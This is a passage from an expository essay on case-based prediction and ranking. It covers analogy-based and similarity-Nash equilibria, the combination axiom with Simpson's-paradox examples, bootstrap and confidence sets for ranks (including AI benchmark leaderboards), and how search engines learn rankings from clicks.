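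Later experiments used games with several stages. Jehiel cites a 2016 centipede experiment by Danz and colleagues, in which subjects learned the overall rate of passing and their play fit his theory better than standard theory. In an experiment by David Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), an adviser reported to a listener over several periods, one of which mattered much more than the rest. If the listener knows only how honest each type of adviser is on average, a dishonest adviser should tell the truth until the important period and then lie. Subjects used this tactic much more often than standard theory predicts, and it earned more on average than the other tactics they chose. Not everyone used it, and Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results by assuming that some subjects group situations and others are fully rational.

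### When past games select the equilibrium

In games with several Nash equilibria, the problem is to predict which one people will play. Argenziano and Gilboa base the prediction on similar past games. They consider a series of games with different players each time, such as revolts in different countries. Every player sees the features of the present game, and the features and outcomes of earlier ones. A player's payoff depends on her own act and on whether the outcome is a success or a failure.

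In their example, a citizen gets 1 if she joins a revolt that succeeds or stays out of one that fails, and 0 otherwise. She therefore joins if she thinks success is more likely than failure. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability 0.9 if everyone joins and 0.1 if nobody does. "Everyone joins" and "nobody joins" are then both Nash equilibria, and the payoffs don't favour either.

Each citizen first estimates the chance of success as its frequency in similar past games, using a similarity function she learns through second-order induction. She then chooses the best act given this estimate. If the citizens' acts are also best replies to one another, they form a *Similarity-Nash equilibrium*.

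With the same record of ten failed revolts and three successful ones, the estimated chance of success is 3 in 13, or 23%, so nobody joins, which is an equilibrium. If the first revolt of a new period succeeds against the odds, as Poland's did, people start to treat the period as relevant, the estimate for the next revolt becomes 100%, and everyone joins. If it fails, the estimate is 3 in 14 and nobody joins. The period determines which equilibrium occurs, although it has no effect on payoffs.

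This doesn't work in every game. In another of their examples, a revolt's chance of success is the square of the share of people who join. Each citizen joins only if the chance of success reaches her own threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If history suggests a 60% chance, 60% of people want to join. But then the chance is only 36%, so 36% want to join, which lowers it to 13%, and so on until nobody joins. The same happens from any starting estimate strictly between 0 and 1, so past successes can't sustain a revolt.

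Argenziano and Gilboa also assume that nobody acts in order to influence later games. They argue that this is reasonable for Polish citizens in 1989, who are unlikely to have joined a revolt for its effect on Czechoslovakia. It is less reasonable for a government that faces one revolt after another. They suggest that Russia fought over Chechnya partly because a successful revolt there would have shown other regions that belonging to Russia no longer mattered. The model leaves out this motive because it has no player who takes part in several games.

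### Which mistakes each idea allows

The two ideas average different things and require different things to be consistent.

| | Analogy-based expectation equilibrium | Similarity-Nash equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What players average | Other people's acts across a group of situations | Outcomes of similar past games |
| What must be consistent | The expected average must match actual play | The players' acts must be best replies to one another |
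| What can be wrong | The expectation in a particular situation, and so the act | The estimated chance of an outcome |

The trusting player's average is exactly right, but trusting in situation 2 is a bad reply to someone who defects, so no Similarity-Nash equilibrium could include it. The citizens, by contrast, misjudge the chance of success, putting it at 23% when it is 10%, or at 100% when it is 90%, but each makes the right choice given what the others do.

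The ideas also differ in the role of history. Jehiel's players respond to averages from play that has settled down, so an early accident matters only if it influenced where play settled. In Argenziano and Gilboa's model, one lucky revolt can change what everyone does next. If citizens reasoned like Jehiel's players and permanently grouped revolts from before and after the new period began, they would expect the same chance of success in both periods. With the same payoffs, they would then make the same choice in both, unless that chance were exactly one half.

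## Whether evidence from separate sets of cases simply adds up

Support tables depend on the combination axiom. Under this axiom, if two separate databases each favour x over y, the two combined must also favour x over y. In several examples, sensible people seem to break this rule.

### John and Mary

One counterexample is Gilboa and Schmeidler's own, about John and Mary. A single case, c, records that Mary chose restaurant x over y, which suggests that John would too. A separate database, D, contains no choices between x and y, so x and y tie given D alone. By the axiom, adding D to c must therefore leave x favoured. But D shows that John and Mary consistently differ about other restaurants, so y is the better guess given all the data.

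In a support table, D's numbers for x and y have equal sums, so adding D can't change how x and y compare. The example therefore violates the assumption that evidence which is neutral by itself stays neutral when added to other evidence.

O'Callaghan replies that the description of c leaves out a variable. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which two drivers pass through the same intersection at different times. Their situations are almost the same, but if one faces a red light and the other a green one, the first driver's behaviour is a bad guide to the second's. On this view, a prudent predictor notices that c is weak evidence, replaces it with a small database that includes copies of the free case to stand for the omitted variable, and checks that her rankings still satisfy the axioms.

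Redescribing the cases works once the predictor knows the colour of the light. In the restaurant example, "Mary, who shares John's tastes, chose x" and "Mary, whose tastes are opposite to John's, chose x" become different case types, which support different restaurants. But only D shows which type Mary's choice belongs to. Since D still adds no support to either restaurant, the combined database can favour y only if the redescribed case favours y on its own. The predictor therefore still has to do the learning that the axiom excludes, by using D to classify Mary's choice before she adds up the support in the table.

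A predictor can break the axiom and still be coherent. O'Callaghan notes that someone who violates only this axiom, and meets some regularity conditions, still ranks eventualities by a score $u(x,D)$ that depends on the whole database. But this score can take far more numbers to specify. For ten eventualities and four case types, a support table has 40 numbers, while an unrestricted score needs 106,260 to cover the 10,626 databases of at most 20 cases.

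### Kidney stones

Another challenge is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when we pool the groups. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates it with a 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments by Charig and colleagues. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B required only a small puncture. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) gives the counts by stone size.

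| Patients | Successes with A | Successes with B | Higher success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | A |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | A |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | B |

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) explains that the reversal occurs because doctors gave B mostly to patients with small stones, a less serious condition. If both treatments had gone to the same mix of patients, 51% with small stones and 49% with large ones, and the success rates within each group had stayed the same, the overall success rates would have been 83% for A and 78% for B.

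Ranking treatments by success rate violates the combination axiom here, because A has the higher rate in both databases but B has the higher rate in the joined one. This happens because the overall rates weight the groups differently. A's weights are 87 for the small-stone group and 263 for the large-stone group, while B's are 270 and 80.

Averaging the beliefs from two databases preserves any ranking they share, provided the weights are the same for every eventuality. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) derives the combination axiom from a weaker form of Billot and colleagues' concatenation assumption, under which the beliefs from two joined databases are a weighted average of the beliefs from each. If recovery is at least as probable as relapse given each database, it is at least as probable in any such average. The average rule for choosing acts doesn't guarantee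 this, because each act has its own denominator and so the weights can differ between acts.

With a success worth 1 and a failure 0, the basic theory of case-based choice subtracts the aspiration level from each result and ranks the treatments by their sums.

| Aspiration level | Small stones: A, B | Large stones: A, B | All: A, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81, 234 | 192, 55 | 273, 289 |
| 0.8 | 11.4, 18 | −18.4, −9 | −7, 9 |
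| 0.9 | 2.7, −9 | −44.7, −17 | −42, −26 |

A leads among small stones only if the level is above 0.84, and among large stones only if it is below 0.75. A can therefore never lead in both groups, so sums satisfy the axiom. But sums also recommend the worse treatment. Each treatment had 350 patients, so changing the level changes both totals by the same amount, and B leads by 16 at every level. Considering only cases with the same size of stone isn't enough to fix this. For a patient with a small stone, the doctor would still choose B at any level below 0.84, because three times as many such patients had B, which gave it a larger total of successes.

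Gilboa and Schmeidler give the same reply to Simpson's paradox as they gave for the Berkeley admissions. One patient's recovery under A is little evidence of whether A works better than B, so the cases should be matched pairs. They add that disjoint pairs can't reproduce the paradox, since it depends on unequal proportions. For the kidney stones, we can form 87 pairs of patients with small stones and 80 with large ones, with one patient from each treatment in every pair. If we match at random within each size, we should expect the following results.

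| Pairs | A succeeds, B fails | B succeeds, A fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 87 with small stones | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| 80 with large stones | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| All 167 | 29.1 | 20.0 |

If each of these pairs adds one point to the treatment that succeeded, the points add up, and A wins in both groups and overall. The axiom then holds, but the pairs use only 334 of the 700 patients, and the doctor must already know that stone size matters. If she pairs all the patients without regard to size, the scores still add up, but B wins by 16 points.

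### A head start for one theory

The axiom also fails when a predictor favours one theory before seeing any data, as with the head start for the fair coin. Suppose a simple theory starts 3 units of log-likelihood ahead of a complex one, and each of two databases favours the complex theory by 2. The simple theory stays ahead by 1 on either database alone, but the complex theory leads by 1 when the two are combined.

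| Data | Gain of the complex theory | Lead of the simple theory | Odds, if the head start is a prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 3 | 20 to 1 for the simple theory |
| Either database | 2 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 for the simple theory |
| Both | 4 | −1 | 2.7 to 1 for the complex theory |

The axiom fails even though the support from each case never changes, because judging the databases separately counts the head start twice and judging them together counts it only once.

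The recombination axiom in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 2010 paper allows each theory a fixed starting score. It handles the double counting by comparing two ways of splitting the same data in two. Both splits count the head start twice, so the simple theory's leads in the two halves add up to the same total in either split. In the example that total is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. If the simple theory leads in both halves of one split, the total is positive, so the complex theory can't lead in both halves of another.

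Ranking the treatments by success rate violates even this weaker axiom in the kidney stone data. Splitting the patients by stone size gives two databases that both favour A. But we could also split the same patients into halves with 175 patients per treatment in each, so that A has 136 successes in one half and 137 in the other, and B has 144 and 145. Both halves then favour B, and no starting score can explain why the two splits disagree.

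To prove their theorem, Gilboa and Schmeidler separate the evidence from the head start. They count a database as evidence for theory a over theory b if adding it to some other database turns a lead for b into a lead for a. The head start was there both before and after the addition, so it can't have caused the change. These comparisons satisfy the four axioms of the 2003 theorem, which then supplies the support numbers. The starting scores come from ties. If a and b tie given some database, b's head start over a must equal that database's net support for a over b. To ensure that the scores found from different pairs of theories agree, the theorem requires that we can extend any database until any three theories tie.

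The condition on ties excludes some people who care only a little about simplicity. Suppose each case of type 1 adds 1 to the score of theory a, and each case of type 2 adds √2 to the score of theory b. The scores are then equal only when the database is empty, and the predictor favours a for its simplicity only in that case. After seven cases of type 1 and five of type 2, b leads by 0.071, so a head start of 0.1 for a would reverse the ranking. After 41 and 29 cases, b leads by only 0.012, which rules out a head start of 0.02. Because b's lead can be arbitrarily small, no positive head start works, and a head start of zero would leave the theories tied when there are no data. No set of starting scores therefore describes this predictor, although she satisfies every axiom except the condition on ties.

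The theorem doesn't determine how large a head start should be. Gilboa and Schmeidler doubt that a popular penalty, the length of a theory's shortest description, matches what people mean by simplicity. The rule $y = 1.30972x$ takes many more bits to write than $y = 2x$, although both are straight lines through the origin. The same number of extra bits could make a theory far more complicated if they encoded steps of logic. But we can measure the head start a person uses. If one copy of a database that favours a rival theory by 2 leaves her simple theory in front and two copies don't, her head start is between 2 and 4. Smaller databases would narrow the range.

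### Patterns that only the joined data show

A starting score does not help when pieces of evidence favor one outcome separately and another together. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 970 have a common disease and 30 have a rare one. Of the 970, 480 get only a rash, 480 get only a fever and 10 get both, while all 30 patients with the rare disease get both. A doctor who knows only that a patient has a rash should favor the common disease, by 490 to 30, and the same is true if she knows only about a fever. If she knows the patient has both, the rare disease leads by 30 to 10.

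An initial advantage for the common disease would explain her judgments so far. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of the example, which they owe to a referee, rules this out by repeating the observations. If the doctor sees the rash on two successive days, the second sighting adds nothing, so she still favours the common disease. The same is true if she sees the fever twice. But given either of two databases that each contain one rash and one fever, she favours the rare disease. Both pairs of databases total two rashes and two fevers, so her judgments violate recombination.

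Gilboa and Schmeidler accept that their axiom excludes this kind of learning, and say it holds if the observations are statistically independent. The observations here aren't independent, because a patient with a rash today will probably have one tomorrow whatever the disease. The doctor can restore additivity by treating a patient's whole set of symptoms as one case, but ten symptoms give 1,024 case types, and she will seldom see the same one twice.

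They also expect trouble with adding up evidence when the question is whether a sequence is random. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, and a biased coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. One toss can't distinguish fair from biased, since heads has a probability of one half either way. Five heads in a row are about nine times as probable if the coin is biased, and so are five tails. But the ten tosses together are about 165 times as probable if the coin is fair.

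Gilboa and Schmeidler answer, as with Berkeley, that every observation has to bear on every theory. We can meet that condition by splitting "biased" into its two versions. These are the log-likelihoods:

| Theory | Five heads | Five tails | All ten tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% heads | −0.5 | −11.5 | −12.0 |
| 90% tails | −11.5 | −0.5 | −12.0 |
| Fair | −3.5 | −3.5 | −6.9 |

Each theory's score for all ten tosses is now the sum of its scores for the two halves, and the axiom holds for every pair of theories.

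John and Mary yield to the same treatment. Suppose there is a 95% chance that their tastes are alike, in which case they agree about 90% of restaurants, and otherwise they agree about 10%. Combining "alike" or "opposite" with "John prefers x" or "John prefers y" makes four theories. Each one's log-probability is a starting score plus a fixed amount for every case, so the evidence adds up. Mary's choice of x, together with different numbers of disagreements about other restaurants, leads to these predictions:

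| Disagreements | Chance that John prefers x |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 86% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12% |

Without Mary's choice, the chance is 50% however often they disagree, just as in the original example.

Evidence from separate sets of cases adds up for specific theories, but not for answers that several theories share. We usually want the answer, and to find its probability we have to add the probabilities of all the theories that imply it. A ranking of theories isn't enough for that. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first implies x while the other two imply y. Then y is more probable, by 0.6 to 0.4. Tripling every log-probability leaves the ranking of the theories unchanged, but it cubes their relative weights, and x now leads by 0.064 to 0.054. The axioms fix the scores only up to such a multiple, so the same ranking of theories is consistent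 with either answer. Gilboa and Schmeidler make a related point when they compare their reasoner with a Bayesian, who has a probability for every set of theories and not only a ranking of single ones.

### If similarity changes slowly

The remaining defence is Argenziano and Gilboa's reply that people revise their similarity judgments only occasionally, so the axioms hold approximately between revisions.

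Suppose that in each of two regions, three revolts failed under an old regime, and under a new regime one revolt failed and one succeeded. A predictor learns whether the regime matters by leaving out each revolt in turn and predicting it from the others.

| Data | Total error if the regime is ignored | Total error if it counts | Estimated chance for the next revolt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One region | 1.25 | 2 | 20% |
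| Both regions | 1.98 | 1.78 | 50% |

With the cases from either region alone, she ignores the regime and predicts failure. With the cases from both, she takes the regime into account, considers only the four revolts under the new one, and finds success and failure equally likely. This violates the combination axiom, which requires failure to remain more likely. If she had kept ignoring the regime when she added the second region, her estimate would have stayed at 20%.

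As long as a forecaster doesn't revise her similarity function, her similarity-weighted counts satisfy the axiom exactly. The quality of the approximation depends on how often forecasters revise their similarity functions, and Argenziano and Gilboa give no data on that. Their results suggest that people have much less reason to revise their judgments about boiling water than about revolutions.

The defence also restricts how anyone could measure a support table. The theorems recover the table's numbers from a person's rankings under many hypothetical databases, and all the rankings must come from the same similarity function. An observer would have to ask her to rank the outcomes for each database using her present judgments of similarity. If she relearned similarity from each database, as the predictor did when the second region was added, her answers would fit no table.

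## What resampling past cases can and cannot reveal

O'Callaghan writes that resampling past cases leads to "the extraction of deeper information", which could mean two things. An observer who sees the rankings from many resamples can work out how much weight the predictor gives each case. The predictor can find out how easily a different draw of cases would have changed her ranking. Neither result adds facts about users or pages beyond those already in her cases and similarity judgments.

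### Recovering the table from the rankings

Suppose the "crane" engine has stored three type 1 searches and one type 2 search. Its scores are 9 for A and 7 each for B and C, but an observer sees only that A comes first and the other two tie. Very many tables produce that ranking. To narrow them down, the observer asks for rankings from other databases built from the same searches.

| Database (type 1, type 2) | Ranking | What one type 2 search offsets |
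| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | C, then A and B tied | 1 type 1 search, between A and B |
| (2, 1) | A and C tied, then B | 2 type 1 searches, between A and C |
| (3, 1) | A, then B and C tied | 3 type 1 searches, between B and C |

Suppose a type 1 search puts A ahead of B by 1 unit. A type 2 search then puts B ahead of A by 1. If a type 1 search puts B ahead of C by $q$, a type 2 search puts C ahead of B by $3q$. A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so it is $1+q$ for a type 1 search and $-(1+3q)$ for a type 2 search. Two type 1 searches and one type 2 search cancel out for A and C, so $2(1+q)=1+3q$, which gives $q=1$. Every gap between the pages now matches the original table, up to the scale and the column constants, which no ranking can determine.

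The observer can then predict rankings she never asked for. For example, after 500 searches of type 1 and 240 of type 2, the order will be A, C, B, with scores of 1,500, 1,460 and 1,240. She could not have learned this from the engine's single ranking from its actual database, so "deeper information" is a fair description of what she has gained.

Three questions were enough because each pair of pages ties at a small whole-number ratio. If A and B swapped places at a ratio of √2, no database would tie them, and the observer could only narrow the range containing the threshold. With databases of up to 20 cases, she could place it between 1.4 and 1.43, and with up to 100 cases, between 1.4138 and 1.4146. She also needs varied cases. If the engine's database held only type 1 searches, every resample would give the order A, B, C, and any three decreasing numbers would fit.

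In O'Callaghan's financial example, the eventualities are possible values of a share's beta, a measure of how strongly its price moves with the market. The cases are past returns, and the support numbers derived from the rankings are log-likelihoods. But the same procedure would recover the numbers just as precisely for a predictor with no insight, such as a fortune teller who ranked outcomes by adding up fixed numbers for patterns of tea leaves.

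### How often another draw would change the ranking

Statisticians use the *bootstrap* to judge how much a result depends on which cases happened to be sampled. They draw cases at random from the full set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some cases may appear more than once and others not at all. They repeat this many times and count the results. O'Callaghan's resampling, by contrast, allows databases of any size and attaches no probabilities to them.

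With three type 1 searches and one type 2 search, each draw has a one in four chance of producing a type 2 search. The chance of $k$ type 2 searches in four draws is

$$\binom{4}{k}\left(\frac14\right)^k\left(\frac34\right)^{4-k}.$$

| Resample (type 1, type 2) | Chance | Scores of A, B, C | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0) | 81/256 | 12, 8, 4 | A |
| (3, 1) | 108/256 | 9, 7, 7 | A |
| (2, 2) | 54/256 | 6, 6, 10 | C |
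| (1, 3) | 12/256 | 3, 5, 13 | C |
| (0, 4) | 1/256 | 0, 4, 16 | C |

A therefore comes first with probability (81 + 108)/256 = 189/256, or about 74%, and C with probability (54 + 12 + 1)/256 = 67/256, or about 26%. B never comes first.

The 74% is the chance that four new searches would also put A first if exactly a quarter of all such users wanted the bird, not the probability that the next user wants page A. The true share is unknown. If it were 40%, C would lead in the long run, but four searches would still put A first 48% of the time. With forty searches in the same proportions as the original four, A stays first in 90% of resamples, so its lead is more secure although the ranking is the same.

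This calculation uses only the four cases and the table. To treat the 74% as evidence about users, the predictor must also assume that past searches are independent draws from the same population as future ones.

Averaging over the resamples may not give her a steadier ranking. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems (2025)* explains that averaging can make the scores from any learning algorithm stable, but the ranking can remain unstable because a tiny change in two scores can reverse their order. With a support table, averaging doesn't change the scores. The average resample contains three type 1 searches and one type 2 search, so the average scores are again 9, 7 and 7. B and C are still tied, and one more search of either type will separate them.

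### Why near ties mislead the bootstrap

Suppose two hospitals are equally good. New samples of patients would put each one ahead half the time, so a good method should report about 50%. The bootstrap instead draws its resamples from the observed results, which contain some luck. If luck put the first hospital ahead by 1.645 standard errors, about 95% of resamples will put it ahead too. For two equally good hospitals with large samples, the share of resamples that put the first one ahead is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Collecting more patients doesn't help, because the lucky gap and the standard error shrink together.

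Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that when contenders are tied or nearly tied, the ordinary bootstrap generally fails to show how likely each place is, though it does correctly identify which places a contender could occupy. In one of their calculations, five contenders are equally good, but one has a result that is a standard error too high. Its average place in the resamples is 1.95 when it should be 3, and its place varies too little from one resample to the next.

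Their remedy is to draw smaller resamples, with $m$ cases out of $n$. If the first hospital's true lead is $g$ standard errors and luck has added $z$ more, the share of resamples that put it ahead is roughly

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{m/n}\,(g+z)\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The right answer is $\Phi(g)$.

| True lead $g$ | Luck $z$ | Right answer | Full-size resamples | Resamples a tenth the size |
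| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.645 | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Smaller resamples reduce a lead that is only luck, but they also make a moderate real lead look doubtful. Hall and Miller show that smaller resamples work when every true gap is either far below the standard error of the full sample or far above that of the smaller one. They can fail when a gap falls between the two. The right resample size therefore depends on the true gaps, which are unknown, and Hall and Miller propose a way to estimate it from the data.

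Hall and Miller applied the bootstrap to 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, which a service for parents ranked by the share of final exams that earned a credit. With the ordinary bootstrap, the 95% intervals for a school's place were more than 14 places wide on average. With resamples of 35.5% of each school's exams, the intervals were 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible places. These intervals reflect only chance variation in the exam results. Hall and Miller point out that the ranking also ignores how able the pupils were when they arrived, which resampling exam results cannot correct.

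The same method is now used to rank AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, each task is a case that adds one point to every model that solved it, so the leaderboard is a support table. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, drew resamples of 268 tasks and ranked 173 models on each one. Two models had tied for first place by solving 79.2% of the 500 tasks, but they came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the next model came first in 26.4%. The top group contained thirteen models that could not be reliably ranked against each other using these tasks.

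Resampling also helped Xu and colleagues correct the leaders' scores. A model that comes first has probably had some good luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. They estimate the excess on this benchmark at 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the record score in 2025. To check the correction on 14 benchmarks, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They know of no general rule for choosing the size of the resamples, but their results changed little when they tried other sizes.

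### Confidence sets for ranks

A *confidence set* for a rank is a range of places that contains the true place with a stated probability, such as 95%. The range of places that a contender occupies in most bootstrap resamples may not be a confidence set. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has reported a range of ranks of this kind for PISA, its test of 15-year-olds.

In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (2020), Mogstad, Romano and colleagues prove that such ranges can be far too narrow when more than two contenders are tied. Suppose all the contenders are equally good and so truly share first place. A range that leaves out only the best 5% of a contender's places in the resamples includes first place only if the contender comes first in at least 5% of them. With two contenders, the range includes first place 95% of the time, as it should. With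 100 contenders, one of the other 99 has usually been so lucky in the original cases that the contender rarely comes first in the resamples. The proof implies that the range then contains the true rank less than 45% of the time, and this figure falls towards zero as more contenders are added.

Their own method uses the differences between scores. They illustrate it with estimates of income mobility for five *commuting zones*, groups of counties that share a local labour market.

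| Commuting zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95% confidence set for its rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

To find Trenton's range, the method computes an interval for the difference between Trenton and each of the other places. The intervals are wide enough that, 95% of the time, all four contain the true differences. The intervals for Linton and Albany lie entirely on opposite sides of zero, which places Linton above Trenton and Albany below it. The intervals for Gordon and Jordan include zero, so their order relative to Trenton is unknown. Trenton must therefore rank second, third or fourth. The method uses the bootstrap or a simulation only to decide how wide the intervals should be, so ties cause no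 problems.

How informative the results are depends heavily on the data. The ranges in the table below hold for every contender in a ranking at once, with 95% confidence.

| Ranking | Leader | Leader's possible places | Contenders that could be the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading scores in 36 OECD countries, 2018 | Estonia | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Mobility in the 50 largest commuting zones, from the children who grew up there | San Francisco | 1 to 4 | 4 |
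| Mobility in the same 50 zones, from families who moved | Seattle | 1 to 44 | 44 |

Both mobility rankings cover the same places. The estimates from families who moved are meant to separate the effect of a place from the kind of family that lives there, but they are much noisier, so they can't rule out any of the 50 zones from the top five.

Smaller areas are harder to rank. A programme in Seattle and King County helped low-income families move to census tracts with estimated mobility in roughly the top third. Mogstad and colleagues examined the area's 397 tracts and could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that even the tract with the lowest estimate belonged in the top third. A complete ranking requires comparing 78,606 pairs of tracts, and at most 30.2% of those pairs differ significantly, even without correcting for the number of comparisons. The version of the paper in the *Review of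 Economic Studies* (2024) also concludes that the rankings of countries and of the 50 largest zones are informative and that finer rankings are much less so.

These methods need large samples, but simple counts allow an exact calculation, which Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe for an opinion poll in *csranks*, a guide to software for ranking. If two parties are equally popular, each person who chose one of them is equally likely to have chosen either. Among four such people, at least three would choose a particular party 5/16 of the time, so a lead of three to one is weak evidence that it is more popular.

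We can adapt this to the crane engine. A and C tie in the long run if two thirds of users want the machine, so we use a coin that lands on "machine" two thirds of the time. It lands on "machine" at least three times in four tosses 59% of the time, and at least thirty times in forty tosses 17% of the time. A's lead after forty searches is therefore less secure than it might seem from A ranking first in 90% of resamples. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets (2025)* extends guarantees of this kind, which hold for any sample size, to a broad class of statistical and machine learning models.

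### Problems that more resampling can't fix

Resampling can only repeat cases that are already in the database. Suppose a quarter of users want a page that lists both meanings of "crane". The chance that four searches include none of these users is 0.75⁴, or 32%, and every resample will then leave them out too. B never comes first in those resamples, although adding two searches by such users to the database would put it first. Larger samples are less likely to miss a type of user, but forty searches still have a 13% chance of missing a type that makes up 5% of the total.

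Dependent cases cause a different error by making a database look larger than it is. Suppose the forty searches came from four users, three who each searched for the machine ten times and one who searched for the bird ten times. Resampling the searches puts A first 90% of the time, but resampling the users puts A first 74% of the time, because there are only four independent observations. O'Callaghan's bond trader deals with the same problem by treating a block of market data as one case.

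Choosing the right unit may not be enough if there are too few units. *From Stochastic to Stable (2026)* examines how often AI search tools such as Gemini and SearchGPT cite particular websites. Two sites may each have five citations, with one site's all coming from a single query and the other's from five different queries. If there are 100 queries and we resample whole queries, the first site disappears from 37% of resamples and the second from 0.6%. The paper finds that bootstrap intervals understate this uncertainty. It warns particularly about sites with roughly 5 to 20 citations, where the intervals look stable but the distributions are still skewed.

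Hall and Miller describe how resampling can create dependence that isn't in the data. Geneticists often rank thousands of genes by their influence on a trait, and resampling patients keeps each patient's genes together. If the genes are nearly independent, this can distort estimates that hold one gene's data fixed. Smaller resamples don't solve the problem, so Hall and Miller suggest resampling each gene separately. This wouldn't suit the crane engine, where one search changes the scores of all three pages.

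Resampling also can't correct a wrong similarity judgment, because every resample uses that judgment. Suppose B's support from a type 2 search should have been 3 instead of 1. The engine would draw the same resamples of its four searches, with the same probabilities, whichever value it used.

| Resample | Chance | First, if B's support is 1 | First, if B's support is 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
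| (4, 0) | 31.6% | A | A |
| (3, 1) | 42.2% | A | A and B tied |
| (2, 2) | 21.1% | C | B and C tied |
| (1, 3) or (0, 4) | 5.1% | C | C |

B goes from never coming first to coming first or tying for first in 63% of resamples. Neither set of resamples shows which table is right. Similarly, if users tend to click on whatever is listed first, every resample repeats that bias.

### Leaving cases out and imagining new ones

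A predictor has to check her predictions against outcomes to find out whether a similarity judgment is wrong. Argenziano and Gilboa's predictor does this by leaving out each past case in turn and predicting its outcome from the others. O'Callaghan calls this close to his own method of adding an imagined case, but the two methods test different things, because only a left-out case has an outcome that can contradict her prediction.

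Suppose a programmer enters the two columns of the crane table in the wrong order, so that searches for the machine support the bird page. The rows for A, B and C become (0, 3), (1, 2) and (4, 1). No row dominates another and the three rows don't lie on a line, so the faulty engine still meets all of O'Callaghan's conditions. It gives sensible rankings without cycles, and it can accommodate new types of search as well as the correct engine can.

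Leaving out each of the forty searches in turn exposes the mistake. The correct engine always ranks A first, which is right for the thirty users who wanted the machine, while the faulty engine always ranks C first, which is right for only ten.

Leaving cases out can also miss a fault that O'Callaghan's test detects. The engine whose threshold between A and D was 2.5 instead of 3 fails the test because no support table fits its rankings. But if no past search falls near that threshold, moving it to 3 changes none of the predictions, whichever cases are left out. The imagined case does reveal the difference, but it doesn't show how common a new type of user will be or which page those users will want.

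Leaving cases out, like the bootstrap, can mislead when cases depend on each other. If one user searched for the bird ten times, nine near-copies remain when we leave out one of her searches. An engine that gives great weight to searches by the same person can predict the missing one very well and still be useless for a new user. To test it fairly, we have to leave out all ten of her searches together.

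## Whether web search engines rank pages this way

Real search engines learn from past searches and clicks, as O'Callaghan's stylised engine does, and some of their parts closely resemble a support table. But much of that learning consists of choosing a formula that then ranks the pages. The clicks also depend on which pages the engine showed.

### From counting clicks to learning a formula

The closest match is Navboost, a Google system that records which results people click for which queries. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case *United States v. Google* describes it as a "memorization system", and a witness called it "just a giant table". Google can create some ranking signals by counting, for example, how many times people clicked a page after a particular query. Ranking by such a count alone would be the popularity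 rule, with a similarity of 1 between identical queries and 0 between different ones. But Google combines its click data with many other signals, such as a page's content and spam score.

Counting past cases fails when a query is new. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.4 million different queries in a sample of 1.8 million search sessions from the Chinese engine Baidu. An engine that learns from past searches therefore has to apply what it learns from one query to others.

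One early approach was to learn which ranking methods to trust. *Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer 2011, first appeared in the 1990s) combines several "search experts", each of which expands a query in its own way. Users' reactions show which pages should have ranked above which others. After each search, the program multiplies each expert's weight by $\beta^{L}$, where $L$ is the share of these comparisons that the expert got wrong and $\beta$ is a number below 1. If $\beta$ is 1/2, an expert that got everything wrong loses half its weight relative to one that got everything right.

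Apart from a constant that all the experts share, the logarithm of an expert's weight is therefore a sum of fixed amounts, one per search. So a support table ranks the experts, but not the pages. Suppose three experts have equal weight, and one ranks three pages A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the weight then favours A over B, B over C and C over A. No order satisfies all three preferences, so Cohen and colleagues look for the order that fits them best, and they prove that this problem is NP-complete.

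Later systems learn a formula that scores each page from features such as how well its text matches the query. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, judge a formula by adding up the positions it would have given to the results people clicked in all past searches. Each search adds a fixed amount to a formula's total, so this is again a support table, with formulas as rows. Suppose an engine has two separate logs of past searches and three candidate formulas, and it picks the formula with the lowest total.

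| Search log | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First log | 100 | 110 | 104 |
| Second log | 110 | 100 | 104 |
| Both logs | 210 | 210 | 208 |

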